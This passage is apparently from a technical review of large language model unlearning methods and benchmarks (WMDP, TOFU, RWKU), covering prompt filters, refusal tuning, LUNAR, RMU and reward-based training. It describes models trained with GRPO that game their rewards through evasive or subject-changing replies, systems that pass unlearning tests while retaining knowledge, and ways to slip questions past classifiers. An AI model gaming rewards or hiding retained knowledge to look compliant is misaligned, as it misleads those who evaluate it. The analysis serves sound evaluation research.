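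RMU brought the biology and cybersecurity scores close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the filter left them well above it. The filter beat RMU by more than ten points in chemistry, but RMU hadn't lowered the chemistry score at all. The filter's main advantage was doing less damage to neighbouring subjects. RMU reduced the virology score to the level of guessing and the computer security score by 20 points, while the filter lowered them by about four points and one point. The filter did worse in a test of conversation, where it scored 6.48 against RMU's 7.10 and the original model's 7.33.

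The filter's second question separates expert questions from ordinary college ones, regardless of whether they are dangerous. The benchmark's forget questions differ from its retain questions in the same way. A harmless research-level question would presumably fail the check too.

All these tests assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks about the forbidden subject but doesn't try to trick the system. The researchers argue that a guardrail may be enough for such users. Their main recommendation is that people who build unlearning methods first compare any computationally intensive fine-tuning method with a prompt and a filter, and find metrics that can distinguish the two kinds of system.

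### Tuning a filter towards the retrained model

Within months, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did the "further engineering" in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. They start from the same objection to refusals, but their system has the original model answer a damaged version of the question.

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model works with. In Liu and colleagues' system, a small classifier estimates the probability that a question belongs to the forget set. If the probability is above a threshold, the system corrupts the question's embeddings, for example by adding random noise to the first number in each token's list or by setting some entries to zero. Otherwise, the question goes through as usual. On TOFU, another small model picks out the tokens that belong to names. The main model, whose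 weights are unchanged, then answers a question in which the author being asked about is no longer recognizable.

The strength of the noise, σ, has to be right. Too little leaves the question readable, and too much may give replies unlike anything a retrained model would write. Liu and colleagues choose σ by aiming at the retrained model's scores. If m_i(σ) is the system's result on the i-th of K scores and v_i is the result that a retrained model would get, they minimize the average gap:

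d(σ) = (1/K) × Σ |m_i(σ) − v_i|

To do this, they measure the gap with slightly more noise and slightly less, and move σ in the direction that shrinks it:

new σ = σ − η × [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

where μ is the size of the trial change and η controls the size of the step. This procedure needs only the system's scores, so it costs little even for a very large model.

A developer who needs unlearning has no retrained model to take v_i from, so Liu and colleagues estimate it. For multiple-choice questions, the estimate can be the score from random guessing. They tuned σ for WMDP on only Zephyr-7B, using 100 questions that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the benchmark, then used the same value for every other model.

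The tuning aimed for a score of 25 per cent on WMDP, and the results came close. Zephyr-7B fell from 64.2 to 24.7 per cent in biology, from 48.3 to 26.5 in chemistry and from 43.1 to 24.4 in cybersecurity, and its MMLU score stayed at 58.9. RMU got 29.7, 47.1 and 28.1 on the same model and lost 1.4 points on MMLU. DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion parameters, fell from 76.5 to 23.2 in biology with no loss on MMLU. Scores this close to the target show that the classifier recognized the questions and that the noise made them unreadable. DeepSeek-V2 still holds all the knowledge behind its original score, even though its results look like perfect unlearning.

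Liu and colleagues also tried simply instructing models to know nothing about the subject. Their results only partly support the idea that prompts work better on stronger models. In biology, the instruction lowered Yi-34B's score by 33 points and Zephyr-7B's by only 1. But it lowered DeepSeek-V2's by 22, although that model is about seven times the size of Yi-34B.

### Passing TOFU's statistical test

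TOFU's statistical comparison with the retrained model produces a p-value, and a high value means the test found no clear difference. When the forget set is a tenth of the authors, the original Llama-2-7B gets 0.0000. Liu and colleagues report 0.98 or more for the version that sets entries to zero, and between 0.87 and 0.92 for the two smaller forget sets. The system's usefulness on other questions matches the original model's to four decimal places because the classifier flagged none of those questions.

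An unchanged model behind a filter can therefore pass the test that comes closest to the classical definition of unlearning. It can do so even when its other scores are nowhere near the retrained model's. These are the averages on the forget questions for Llama-2-7B with 1 per cent of the authors forgotten:

| | Probability of the stored answer | ROUGE-L | Truth-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
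| Retrained model | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Original model, noise added | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Original model, entries set to zero | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The version with noise assigns the stored answer about a two-thousandth of the probability that the retrained model does, and its replies share far fewer words with the stored answer. It still gets a p-value of 0.92 because the test uses only truth ratios. This forget set also has just 40 questions, so the test has little data for detecting a difference.

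Noise is also the less dependable of the two versions. When 5 per cent of the authors are forgotten, its p-value is 0.96 in the main results but between 0.01 and 0.27 in a separate comparison of three ways to apply the noise.

The estimate of the retrained model's scores matters less than the method's design suggests. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a target unrelated to the task, which was to make the replies resemble stock refusals and "I don't know" answers. TOFU's p-value fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, and accuracy on WMDP chemistry went from 26.6 to 25.8. The exact target seems to make little difference once the question is unreadable.

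### What the classifier learns to recognize

Because the main model is intact, the unlearning result depends entirely on the classifier, which can score well for the wrong reason. Benchmark questions from WMDP and MMLU usually start with a line that names the subject. The first WMDP classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained relied on that line rather than the question below it. After the Carnegie Mellon researchers noticed the problem, Liu and colleagues removed the line and trained a new classifier with 3,000 synthetic questions.

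A classifier also needs examples of each subject. When Liu and colleagues gave one 100 biology questions, 100 cybersecurity questions and only 2 chemistry questions, it missed 27 per cent of the forget questions. Treating every uncertain case as forbidden reduced the miss rate to 13 per cent, but the system then flagged about 10 per cent of the retain questions.

In a copyright test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on BBC articles until it could recite them, then tried to prevent this by corrupting its prompts. On a combined measure of similarity to the original text, the fine-tuned model initially scored 71.2 points away from a model that had not trained on the articles. Corrupting the prompts reduced the gap to 1.5 points. The test prompts were headlines, and the classifier had been trained only on headlines. They acknowledge that stopping more sophisticated attempts to extract the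 articles would require training the classifier on sentences from them too.

The TOFU classifier missed only 1.5 per cent of rephrased questions and 7.5 per cent of questions wrapped in jailbreak-style text, and further training reduced those rates to 0.5 and 1.75 per cent. A classifier that reads only the beginning or end of a long prompt is easier to fool, because a user can hide the question between stretches of harmless text. The system could prevent this by checking long prompts in overlapping pieces. The classifier offers no protection against someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without it.

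### Written rules in place of a classifier

All these systems face a practical problem because removal requests keep coming. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, May 2026) addresses it with a system that writes rules about what to refuse and adds new ones with each request. An embedding model turns each forget question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions lie close together. The system groups the questions into clusters, and a language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a rule that describes them. One rule covers requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents". The system keeps each rule and the centre of its cluster, and discards the questions.

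If a new question is far from every cluster centre, the main model answers it. Otherwise, a language model compares the question with the three nearest rules and decides whether to refuse.

Pan and Wang also reran the two-question WMDP filter from the Carnegie Mellon study with newer models. The table gives the percentage of questions that each system refused.

| System | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
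|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter, Qwen3-14B | 47.0 | 59.6 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| ICCU, Qwen3-14B | 96.0 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 3.3 |
| Older filter, Llama-3-8B | 39.5 | 63.7 | 32.8 | 14.5 |
| ICCU, Llama-3-8B | 96.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |

The older filter recognized fewer than half of the biology questions, which may be why it did poorly compared with RMU in 2024. A filter that flagged 42 per cent of them and made the model guess on those questions would have produced the 47.5 per cent accuracy in that study.

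Pan and Wang seem to have built ICCU's clusters from the same questions they later used to test it. Their biology forget set has 1,273 samples, the same as the number of questions in WMDP's biology test, and the figures for the other two subjects also match. A test question would then lie close to a cluster centre partly because it had helped to define that centre, which may have raised ICCU's refusal rates on WMDP. With Llama-3-8B, the distance check alone refused between 98 and 99 per cent of WMDP questions and 5 per cent of MMLU questions. Adding the written rules reduced the false refusals to 3 per cent but let a few more WMDP questions through.

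On TOFU, where using the forget questions is normal practice, ICCU with Llama-3-8B refused 92.5 per cent of the forget questions, which cover a tenth of the authors, and 0.6 per cent of the others. A simple classifier trained on labelled questions did better, at 100 and 0 per cent. But the classifier had learned to recognize English questions, and it refused only 49 per cent of the forget questions in French, 11 per cent in Russian and 7 per cent in Chinese. ICCU, whose embedding model works across languages, refused at least 90 per cent in all three, though in Chinese it also refused 28 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

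### A score that follows from the refusal rate

ICCU can also make the decision and produce the answer in a single step. On WMDP, the model gets a fifth option, E, to choose when a question matches a rule. If it chooses E, the system replaces that with a random letter from A to D. This fixes b in the formula above at 25 per cent, so the refusal rate and the original model's accuracy should be enough to predict the final score. For Qwen3-14B, they are:

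| | Original accuracy | Share refused | Predicted accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 79.6 | 91.1 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.9 | 88.8 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Chemistry | 59.1 | 96.6 | 26.2 | 26.2 |

The prediction assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions it doesn't refuse as it was on the whole test. It closely matches the reported scores, so those scores contain almost no information beyond the refusal rate.

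Pan and Wang compared these scores with those of fine-tuning methods. ICCU lost little general ability, scoring 73.3 per cent on MMLU against the original model's 74.7, while RMU fell to 59.9. RMU had to run three times in a row, once for each subject, which is harder than the single run that had lowered another model's score by one point. The strongest fine-tuning method in the comparison, O³, also depends on recognizing the question. It trains a small add-on to the weights for each request, and a detector sets the add-on's strength by how closely the question resembles the forgotten data. O³ scored between 23.0 and 26.7 per cent on the WMDP subjects and 61.9 on MMLU.

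On TOFU, the single-step version instead requires the model to report whether a question that passes the distance check matches a rule, and also to answer it "as if no rules existed". If the model reports a match, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know", so the user doesn't see the fact even if the model has just generated it. With a tenth of the invented authors to forget, this system's ROUGE-L score on the forget questions is 0.059, while a Llama-3-8B that never trained on those authors scores 0.170. Pan and Wang count lower scores as better, so this system, which hides answers the model can still generate, ranks ahead of a model that never learned them.

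Pan and Wang had the system process 20 requests, each covering five authors, and the refusal rate for any earlier request changed by no more than two percentage points as later ones arrived. They write in the paper's limitations that the knowledge stays in the weights, and they see an advantage in this because a developer can reverse a request just by deleting its rules.

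## Models trained to refuse

Anyone who copies the weights without ICCU's rules gets the original model. Refusal tuning avoids this problem by changing the weights so that the model itself refuses. This makes it look more like unlearning than a filter does, but the model may have learned only to refuse.

### What the training rewards

The simplest version replaces the answers in the forget set. "Where was X born?" gets the new answer "I don't know", or one of a list of similar phrases, and the developer fine-tunes the model on these pairs together with ordinary retain examples. Write π(y | q) for the probability that the model being trained gives reply y to question q. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

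L = − mean over forget questions of log π(refusal | q) − mean over retain questions of log π(a | q)

where a is the stored answer. For a forget question, "Lisbon" appears nowhere in this formula. Its probability falls only because the refusal takes probability away from every other reply.

The preference-based version does mention the right answer. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Here the refusal is the preferred reply and the original answer is the rejected one:

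L = − mean over forget questions of log σ( β × [ log(π(refusal | q) / π₀(refusal | q)) − log(π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)) ] )

where π₀ is the original model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how far the model must move from the original to satisfy the loss. Developers usually add a retain term here too. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely than it was in the original model, and also when the answer becomes less likely. Leaving out the refusal gives negative preference optimization, apart from a constant factor.

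DPO penalizes the answer as a whole sentence, though, and a model can make a whole sentence unlikely by changing only how it starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model starts its reply with "X" 95 per cent of the time and, after "X was born in", continues with "Lisbon" 95 per cent of the time. The full answer then has a probability of about 0.90. If training changes only the opening, so that the model starts with "X" once in a thousand replies and otherwise declines, the answer's probability falls to about 0.001, but the model still continues "X was born in" with "Lisbon" 95 per cent of the time. If the refusal's probability also rises from 0.001 to 0.9, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.23 with β at 0.1. Real training may also disturb the later words, but neither loss requires it.

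### LUNAR

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, don't teach the model a new refusal. They make forget questions set off a refusal it already has. Their method, published in February 2025, is a form of redirection that works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. It has four steps:

1. Collect reference prompts that the model already declines. These can be harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist. For the second kind, Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws.
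2. At one layer, average the activations over the reference prompts and subtract the average over the forget prompts. The difference, r, points from "questions about the forget set" to "questions I decline".
3. Set a target for each prompt. If the original activation is a, the target is a + r for a forget prompt and a for a retain prompt.
4. Train the layer's down-projection, a matrix near the end of the layer's computation, to produce these targets. All other weights stay frozen.

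With a′ for the activation after training, the loss is

L = mean over forget prompts of ‖a′ − (a + r)‖ + mean over retain prompts of ‖a′ − a‖

To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues compare the model's replies with phrases such as "I apologize that I don't have access to this information". They pick the layer that yields replies most similar to these phrases and least similar to unrelated reasons for refusing, such as danger. Without the second condition, a model redirected towards harmful requests might refuse a question about the date of a contract by calling it unethical.

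No nonlinear step follows the down-projection within this part of the layer, so the training amounts to linear regression, and Shen and colleagues derive its exact solution. The training cannot change how earlier layers represent a forget question, because those layers are frozen. They also supply the regression's inputs. The new matrix can change its output for forget questions but not for retain questions only if those inputs still distinguish the two, so a LUNAR model must still recognize the subject in order to refuse.

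Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on TOFU and on PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented contracts. They combine forgetting and retention in a deviation score:

deviation = 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

F and R are the shares of the stored answers' words that appear in the model's replies to forget and retain questions. Lower is better. A second score, refusal quality, measures how closely the replies resemble a set of good refusals, and higher is better. These are the results for Llama2-7B:

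| | PISTOL deviation | PISTOL refusal quality | TOFU deviation | TOFU refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 34.1 | 0.355 | 31.7 | 0.429 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 0.353 | 40.7 | 0.456 |
| Negative preference optimization | 39.8 | 0.352 | 33.4 | 0.509 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 22.8 | 0.524 | 15.2 | 0.515 |
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 0.677 | 14.9 | 0.608 |

LUNAR beats both forms of likelihood suppression by a wide margin, although on TOFU its deviation is almost the same as DPO's. Both refusal methods also beat the retrained model.

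This is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated aim of a model that "closely mimics the behavior of a retrained model". Shen and colleagues describe a retrained model as one that openly states that it cannot answer. But when their own retrained model is asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies, it gives 05-09-2002 instead of the stored answer, 06-02-1998, and they label this reply a hallucination. LUNAR replies that it "cannot determine the effective date". That may be a better reply for a user, but it scores well because it differs from the retrained model's reply. Shen and colleagues also argue that retraining is not enough to control content, because a user can put the missing information back into the prompt. That is a reason to want a refusal, which is a different goal from deletion.

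*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the LUNAR paper, later tested LUNAR using TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model. On Llama-3.1-8B, LUNAR's p-value, where higher is better, averaged 0.62, 0.54 and 0.16 with 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the authors forgotten, while negative preference optimization averaged 0.81, 0.24 and 0.00. LUNAR did better on the two larger forget sets, but its 5 per cent result had a standard deviation of 0.41 across three runs. On a one-billion-parameter model with 5 per cent forgotten, LUNAR scored 0.00. Even LUNAR's high scores are weak evidence of deletion, because Liu and colleagues passed the same test by putting a filter in front of an unchanged model.

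Shen and colleagues also tried to undo the redirection. When they skipped the three altered layers in a version of Llama2-7B, the share of the stored answers' words that appeared in its replies rose from 0.007 to 0.117. Storing the weights at lower precision raised it to 0.167, and subtracting r from the activations recovered nothing. They conclude that the model remains unusable on the forget set. But they measured recovery by matching words in free replies, so a model that kept declining to answer, or that the attack had damaged, would score low even if it still knew the answers.

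### Taking away the option to decline

A forced choice avoids this problem. The evaluator gives the model a question with four options, tells it to output one letter, and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, even if the model would otherwise have written "I don't know". As with the truth ratio, refusal training that shrinks all four probabilities by the same factor doesn't change which one is highest.

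If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest,

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

so an accuracy of 50 per cent corresponds to knowing a third of the answers.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, apply this test to models that take images as well as text. Their benchmark has 500 invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, and they try to make the models forget 5 per cent of these people. Most of the diagnostic results come from testing the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 120 multiple-choice questions.

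The first two controls leave the weights unchanged. One instructs the model to reply "I don't know". The other, steering, adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. LUNAR makes a similar change permanently.

| | Correct, normal test (%) | Exact "I don't know" (%) | Correct, forced choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.67 | 0 | 64.17 |
| Instruction to decline | 0 | 100 | 43.33 |
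| Steering | 0 | 92.50 | 45.83 |

On the normal test, both controls appear to have forgotten everything. The forced-choice test shows that they retain information, because both score above the roughly 33 per cent that random guessing would rarely exceed on 120 questions. But it underestimates how much they retain. By the formula above, the original model retains about 52 per cent of the answers and the two controls appear to retain 24 and 28 per cent, even though all three have identical weights. Pressure to refuse must have disturbed the ranking of the options without removing any information. A score well above chance therefore shows that information survived, but a score lower than the original model's doesn't measure how much a method deleted.

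Chen and colleagues' own method trains forgetting and refusal separately, with three losses at once:

- The *knowledge channel* lowers the probability of the words that carry the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it penalizes only "Jasper Norwood". The loss is a form of negative preference optimization.
- The *behaviour channel* teaches the model to decline. A frozen copy of the original model receives an instruction that it has no information about the person, and the model in training learns to match the copy's word probabilities on its own replies. Chen and colleagues first set the copy's probability for the forgotten name or detail to zero, because the copy tends to complete the fact once a reply has started to reveal it.
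- The *retain channel* works the same way for people the model should remember, except that the frozen copy receives the right answer.

They then removed one part at a time. GPT-4o-mini rated 50 open-ended replies from 0 to 5, both for appropriate refusal and for avoiding the target answer. The other figures are percentages.

| Version | Correct, normal test | Correct, forced choice | Refusal rating | Avoids target | Correct on retain set | Refusals on retain set |
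|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.00 | 15.83 | 4.42 | 4.90 | 62.33 | 1.16 |
| No knowledge channel | 42.50 | 50.00 | 4.10 | 4.90 | 49.18 | 0.53 |
| No behaviour channel | 53.33 | 58.33 | 1.09 | 4.88 | 60.17 | 0.00 |
| No zeroing of target words | 16.67 | 21.67 | 4.50 | 4.90 | 57.04 | 0.42 |
| No retain channel | 3.33 | 8.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 100.00 |

Without the knowledge channel, the method is refusal tuning. The resulting model's open-ended replies score 4.10 for refusal and 4.90 for not giving the answer away, and the full method also scores 4.90 on the latter. Yet the model still picks the right option in half of the forced-choice questions. An evaluator who read only the open-ended replies would have no reason to doubt that the model had forgotten.

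Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge channel removes the knowledge and the behaviour channel supplies the refusal. The third row doesn't fit that division. With the knowledge channel active and the behaviour channel removed, the model still gets 58.33 per cent in the forced choice, close to the original model's 64.17. Lowering the probability of "Jasper Norwood" reduced the forced-choice score less than refusal training did. Only the two channels together brought the score down to 15.83 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain why. Since an instruction to refuse can lower the score by 21 points without deleting anything, some of the full method's drop may also be interference.

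Chen and colleagues also checked whether the model's accuracy had fallen below 25 per cent because it had learned to avoid the right option. The model ranked the right option last in 24.17 per cent of the questions, about as often as chance predicts. When they rotated the options so that the right one appeared once in each position, accuracy was 27.71 per cent. An attacker could therefore learn almost nothing from how the model ranked the options on these questions. But on reworded questions with altered photographs of the same people, the model still chose correctly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 60.83 per cent for the original model, so much of what it had apparently forgotten was still accessible.

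A forced-choice test still scores the model's answers, so a system designed for that format can pass it, as ICCU does by answering with random letters.

Chen and colleagues train their model without changing its original weights. They store all the training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones, and switch the adapter off to get their frozen copy. A developer who released the adapter as a separate file would also be releasing the original model. For this reason, when Shen and colleagues use an adapter with LUNAR, they merge the new weights into the model.

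### Four rewards and four kinds of reply

Reinforcement learning doesn't specify the reply in advance. The model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same question, and each one's reward is compared with the average for the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

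Training raises the probability of replies with a positive A and lowers the rest. If all the replies get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used GRPO to make Qwen2.5 models of four sizes forget ten of RWKU's famous people, including Karl Marx, Bruce Lee and Serena Williams. They compared four rewards:

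- *Word filter*: F = 1 if the reply contains no term from a list of forbidden names and concepts, and 0 otherwise.
- *Word filter against refusals*: 0.4F + 0.6NF, where N is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is not a refusal.
- *Judge*: a language model gives 1.0 to a useful reply about the broader topic that reveals nothing about the person. Leaks and refusals get 0, and weaker replies get something in between.
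- *Refusal*: the same classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is a refusal.

The larger models answered almost every question about these people directly, so the replies in a group tended to get the same reward and training had nothing to reinforce. Balbastre and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models briefly on general replies about neighbouring topics before GRPO. Afterwards, a separate language model judged the replies to 60 held-out questions per person. The table gives the three-billion-parameter model's results as medians across the ten people. A reply can count in more than one column.

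| Reward | Change in RWKU forget score | Reveals information (%) | Useful on the broader topic (%) | Refuses or avoids the topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | −0.316 | 32.5 | 60.0 | 73.3 |
| Word filter against refusals | −0.217 | 45.0 | 95.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge | −0.218 | 1.7 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
| Refusal | −0.261 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 |

Scores on RWKU fell under every reward, but the size of the fall is almost no guide to what the model learned to do. The model trained with the word filter has the best score, yet it reveals information in a third of its replies. The models trained with the second and third rewards have nearly the same score, but one leaks information in 45 per cent of replies and the other in under 2 per cent.

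The two smallest models trained on the word filter refused or avoided the topic in at least 98 per cent of their replies, although the filter has no rule about refusing. Saying nothing about the topic is an easy way to avoid forbidden words. The seven-billion-parameter model mostly kept discussing the topic and leaked information in half of its replies, presumably in words that weren't on the list.

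Penalizing refusals sometimes produced evasion. Asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Marx, one model apologized, cited an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security" and offered help with something else. The classifier didn't label this a refusal, so the reply earned a high reward. When refusals were rewarded, the classifier made the opposite error. Asked about Marlon Brando's influence on acting, a model replied only, "This method is transformative," and the classifier labeled the reply a refusal.

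The judge reward led to replies that change the subject. Asked about the martial art that Bruce Lee created, a model wrote several sentences about taekwondo, aerobics and karate films, some of them inaccurate, and received the full score of 1.0. This reward had some advantages in the comparison. The preliminary fine-tuning taught the models the kind of reply that scores well under it, as Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge, and the final evaluation used similar criteria, though with a different judge. They trained only once for each combination of person, model and reward, and they say that they measured behaviour, not what remained in the weights.

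RWKU's forget score can also barely change when a model's behaviour changes completely. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the refusal reward declined or avoided every held-out question for the typical person, but its forget score fell by only 0.024. Training the same model on the judge reward instead lowered the score by 0.163. The held-out questions had the same form as the training questions, whereas RWKU also uses fill-in-the-blank sentences and prompts designed to trick the model. The habit of declining may not have carried over to those. Ye, Zhang and Wu built a benchmark called ORT to measure this dependence on the form of the question.

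## Models changed to give a different answer

An unlearned model can avoid the target answer without refusing. *REDaCT* sorts replies that leak nothing into coherent refusals, invented content and incoherent text. A developer can produce invented content by fine-tuning the model on random wrong answers, but the better-known methods either choose the replacement more carefully or change the activations inside the model.

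### Generic words for Harry Potter

In October 2023, before TOFU, MUSE, RWKU or WMDP existed, Eldan and Russinovich tried to give their model a harmless alternative for every token in the Harry Potter novels. They wanted each alternative to be what a model that had never trained on the books would have predicted, which they call the generic prediction. They had no such model, so they combined two estimates of its predictions.

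One estimate uses a *reinforced model*. They trained Llama2-7b on the books for three more passes, after which it brought up Harry Potter with almost no prompting. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, for example. If the extra training makes a token more likely, that token probably has something to do with the books. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. With v for the original model's logit and v⁺ for the reinforced model's,

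generic logit = v − α × max(0, v⁺ − v)

Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra training raises the logit of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" from 10 to 12 and leaves "law" at 4. The generic logit is then 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 for "magic" and 4 for "law", so "law" becomes the prediction.

This doesn't work if the original model already gives "Ron" such a high probability that more training hardly changes it. It can also backfire if the extra training only reverses which of two characters is more likely. When "Hermione" becomes more likely and "Ron" less likely, the formula penalizes "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" as the most likely next word.

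The other estimate uses a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 pick out names and expressions peculiar to the books from random passages and suggest a neutral replacement for each. Hogwarts becomes "Mystic Academy", Quidditch becomes "Skyball" and Harry becomes "Jon". They made these replacements throughout the text and ran the original model on the result. The model's predictions for the translated text replace v in the formula, and the token with the highest generic logit becomes the training target.

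They then fine-tuned the model on the *original* text with the new targets. The input still contains "Harry Potter studies", but training pushes the model towards a continuation that would suit anybody. In one passage, the target after a mention of Ron and Hermione is "Jack" where the book has "Harry". In another, the characters direct their "gaze" rather than their wands into every corner.

Replacing names this way can produce nonsense. From the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model would learn that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon. To avoid this, Eldan and Russinovich left repeated names within each 512-token block out of the training loss, and lowered the logits of replacements for names that had already appeared.

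The familiarity grade fell from 0.290 to 0.040 in the first 20 steps, which was most of its total fall. Eldan and Russinovich used a second measure that needs no judge. For 30 prompts, they sorted the likely next tokens by hand into generic ones and ones specific to the books, then added up the probability of the specific ones. The average total fell from 0.244 to 0.006 after 120 steps. After the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero, and that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. General ability fell only slightly. The largest drop on any of the seven general tests was 0.026, and the score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, went from 0.663 to 0.657.

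The dictionary contributed more than the reinforced model. Without the dictionary, the method had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". It could reach the same familiarity grade without the reinforced model, but the WinoGrande score fell to 0.61.

The finished model describes Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and says his best friends are a talking cat and a dragon. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists further examples, in which the model denies that a book series called "Harry Potter" exists but calls *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty.

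This method comes closer than most to meeting the classical definition of unlearning, because its targets estimate what a retrained model would predict. But the model only learns to produce those targets after text resembling the forget set. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model, when asked in Russian who Harry Potter is, correctly describes him as a character from J. K. Rowling's novels. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that the books' distinctive vocabulary made their task easier, and a chemistry textbook has few words like "Quidditch" to put in a dictionary.

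### RMU

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, needs no replacement text. Li and colleagues designed it for hazardous knowledge, where they wanted to disable a whole subject and not just a list of answers. It works at one layer of the model. Before training, they draw a random vector u of length 1, which then stays fixed. With a for a token's original activation at that layer, a′ for its activation in the model being trained, and c for a constant that sets the size of the target,

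L_forget = mean over forget tokens of ‖a′ − c·u‖²

L_retain = mean over retain tokens of ‖a′ − a‖²

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

LUNAR's loss has the same two parts, but its target for a forget prompt leads to a refusal, while RMU's target has no meaning. Li and colleagues found that when activations on hazardous text become large in an early layer, the later layers have trouble processing them. RMU training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

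*Forget What Comes Next* helps explain why this works. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that RMU collapses the representations of the forget set to a single point. If every hazardous sentence produces the same activation, that activation can't help predict the next token. The paper proves a bound on how strongly the two still depend on each other:

dependence ≤ L_k² × d × p_max × L_forget

Dependence here is a statistic that equals zero when two quantities are independent. The symbol d is the number of entries in the activation vector, p_max is the frequency of the most common token in the batch, and L_k is a constant that depends on how the statistic compares activations. The dependence approaches zero as the forget loss approaches zero.

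This independence is weaker than the kind in Deeb and Roger's criterion, because the bound applies to the activations that forget-set text produces, while their criterion applies to the weights. RMU could reduce its loss to zero on every hazardous document without changing any weights in the later layers.

Li and colleagues trained on biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, without using WMDP's questions. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the gain in safety would be worth the loss of general ability. RMU therefore left the chemistry score unchanged in the Carnegie Mellon comparison. It damaged virology because the retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gave little information about which parts of biology to spare. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets for each subject but found that RMU worked better without them, since training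 on text too close to the forget set could teach the model the same material again.

The method also worked on larger models:

| Accuracy (%) | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. Of these, SCRUB lowered the biology score the most, but only to 43.8 per cent, and it cut the conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43.

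On the benchmark's website, Li and colleagues write that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". That page describes CUT, the method they released before RMU. They are more cautious in the paper, where they acknowledge that because training changes only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Two later papers support the cautious reading. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) shows that one ordinary token from the forget set can make an RMU-type model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. The model must still be detecting the token to react to it. The paper compares such tokens to the triggers in a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to respond abnormally to a particular input.

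*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with one that represents truthfulness. This still produced unlearning in Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, and both models also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The developer can therefore add a new behaviour by choosing where to send the activations.

RMU remains a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, presents a method that gets lower biology and cybersecurity scores than RMU on two models, and slightly higher MMLU scores. The paper measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP, which can't show whether the knowledge is gone.

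### Turning Stephen King into Donald Trump

Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), which Ye and colleagues published in 2025, redirects a model's activations for the subject to be forgotten toward those for a replacement subject. It made Llama3-8B name *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel. ROCR needs only the names of the two subjects, and it calculates the weight changes directly, without training.

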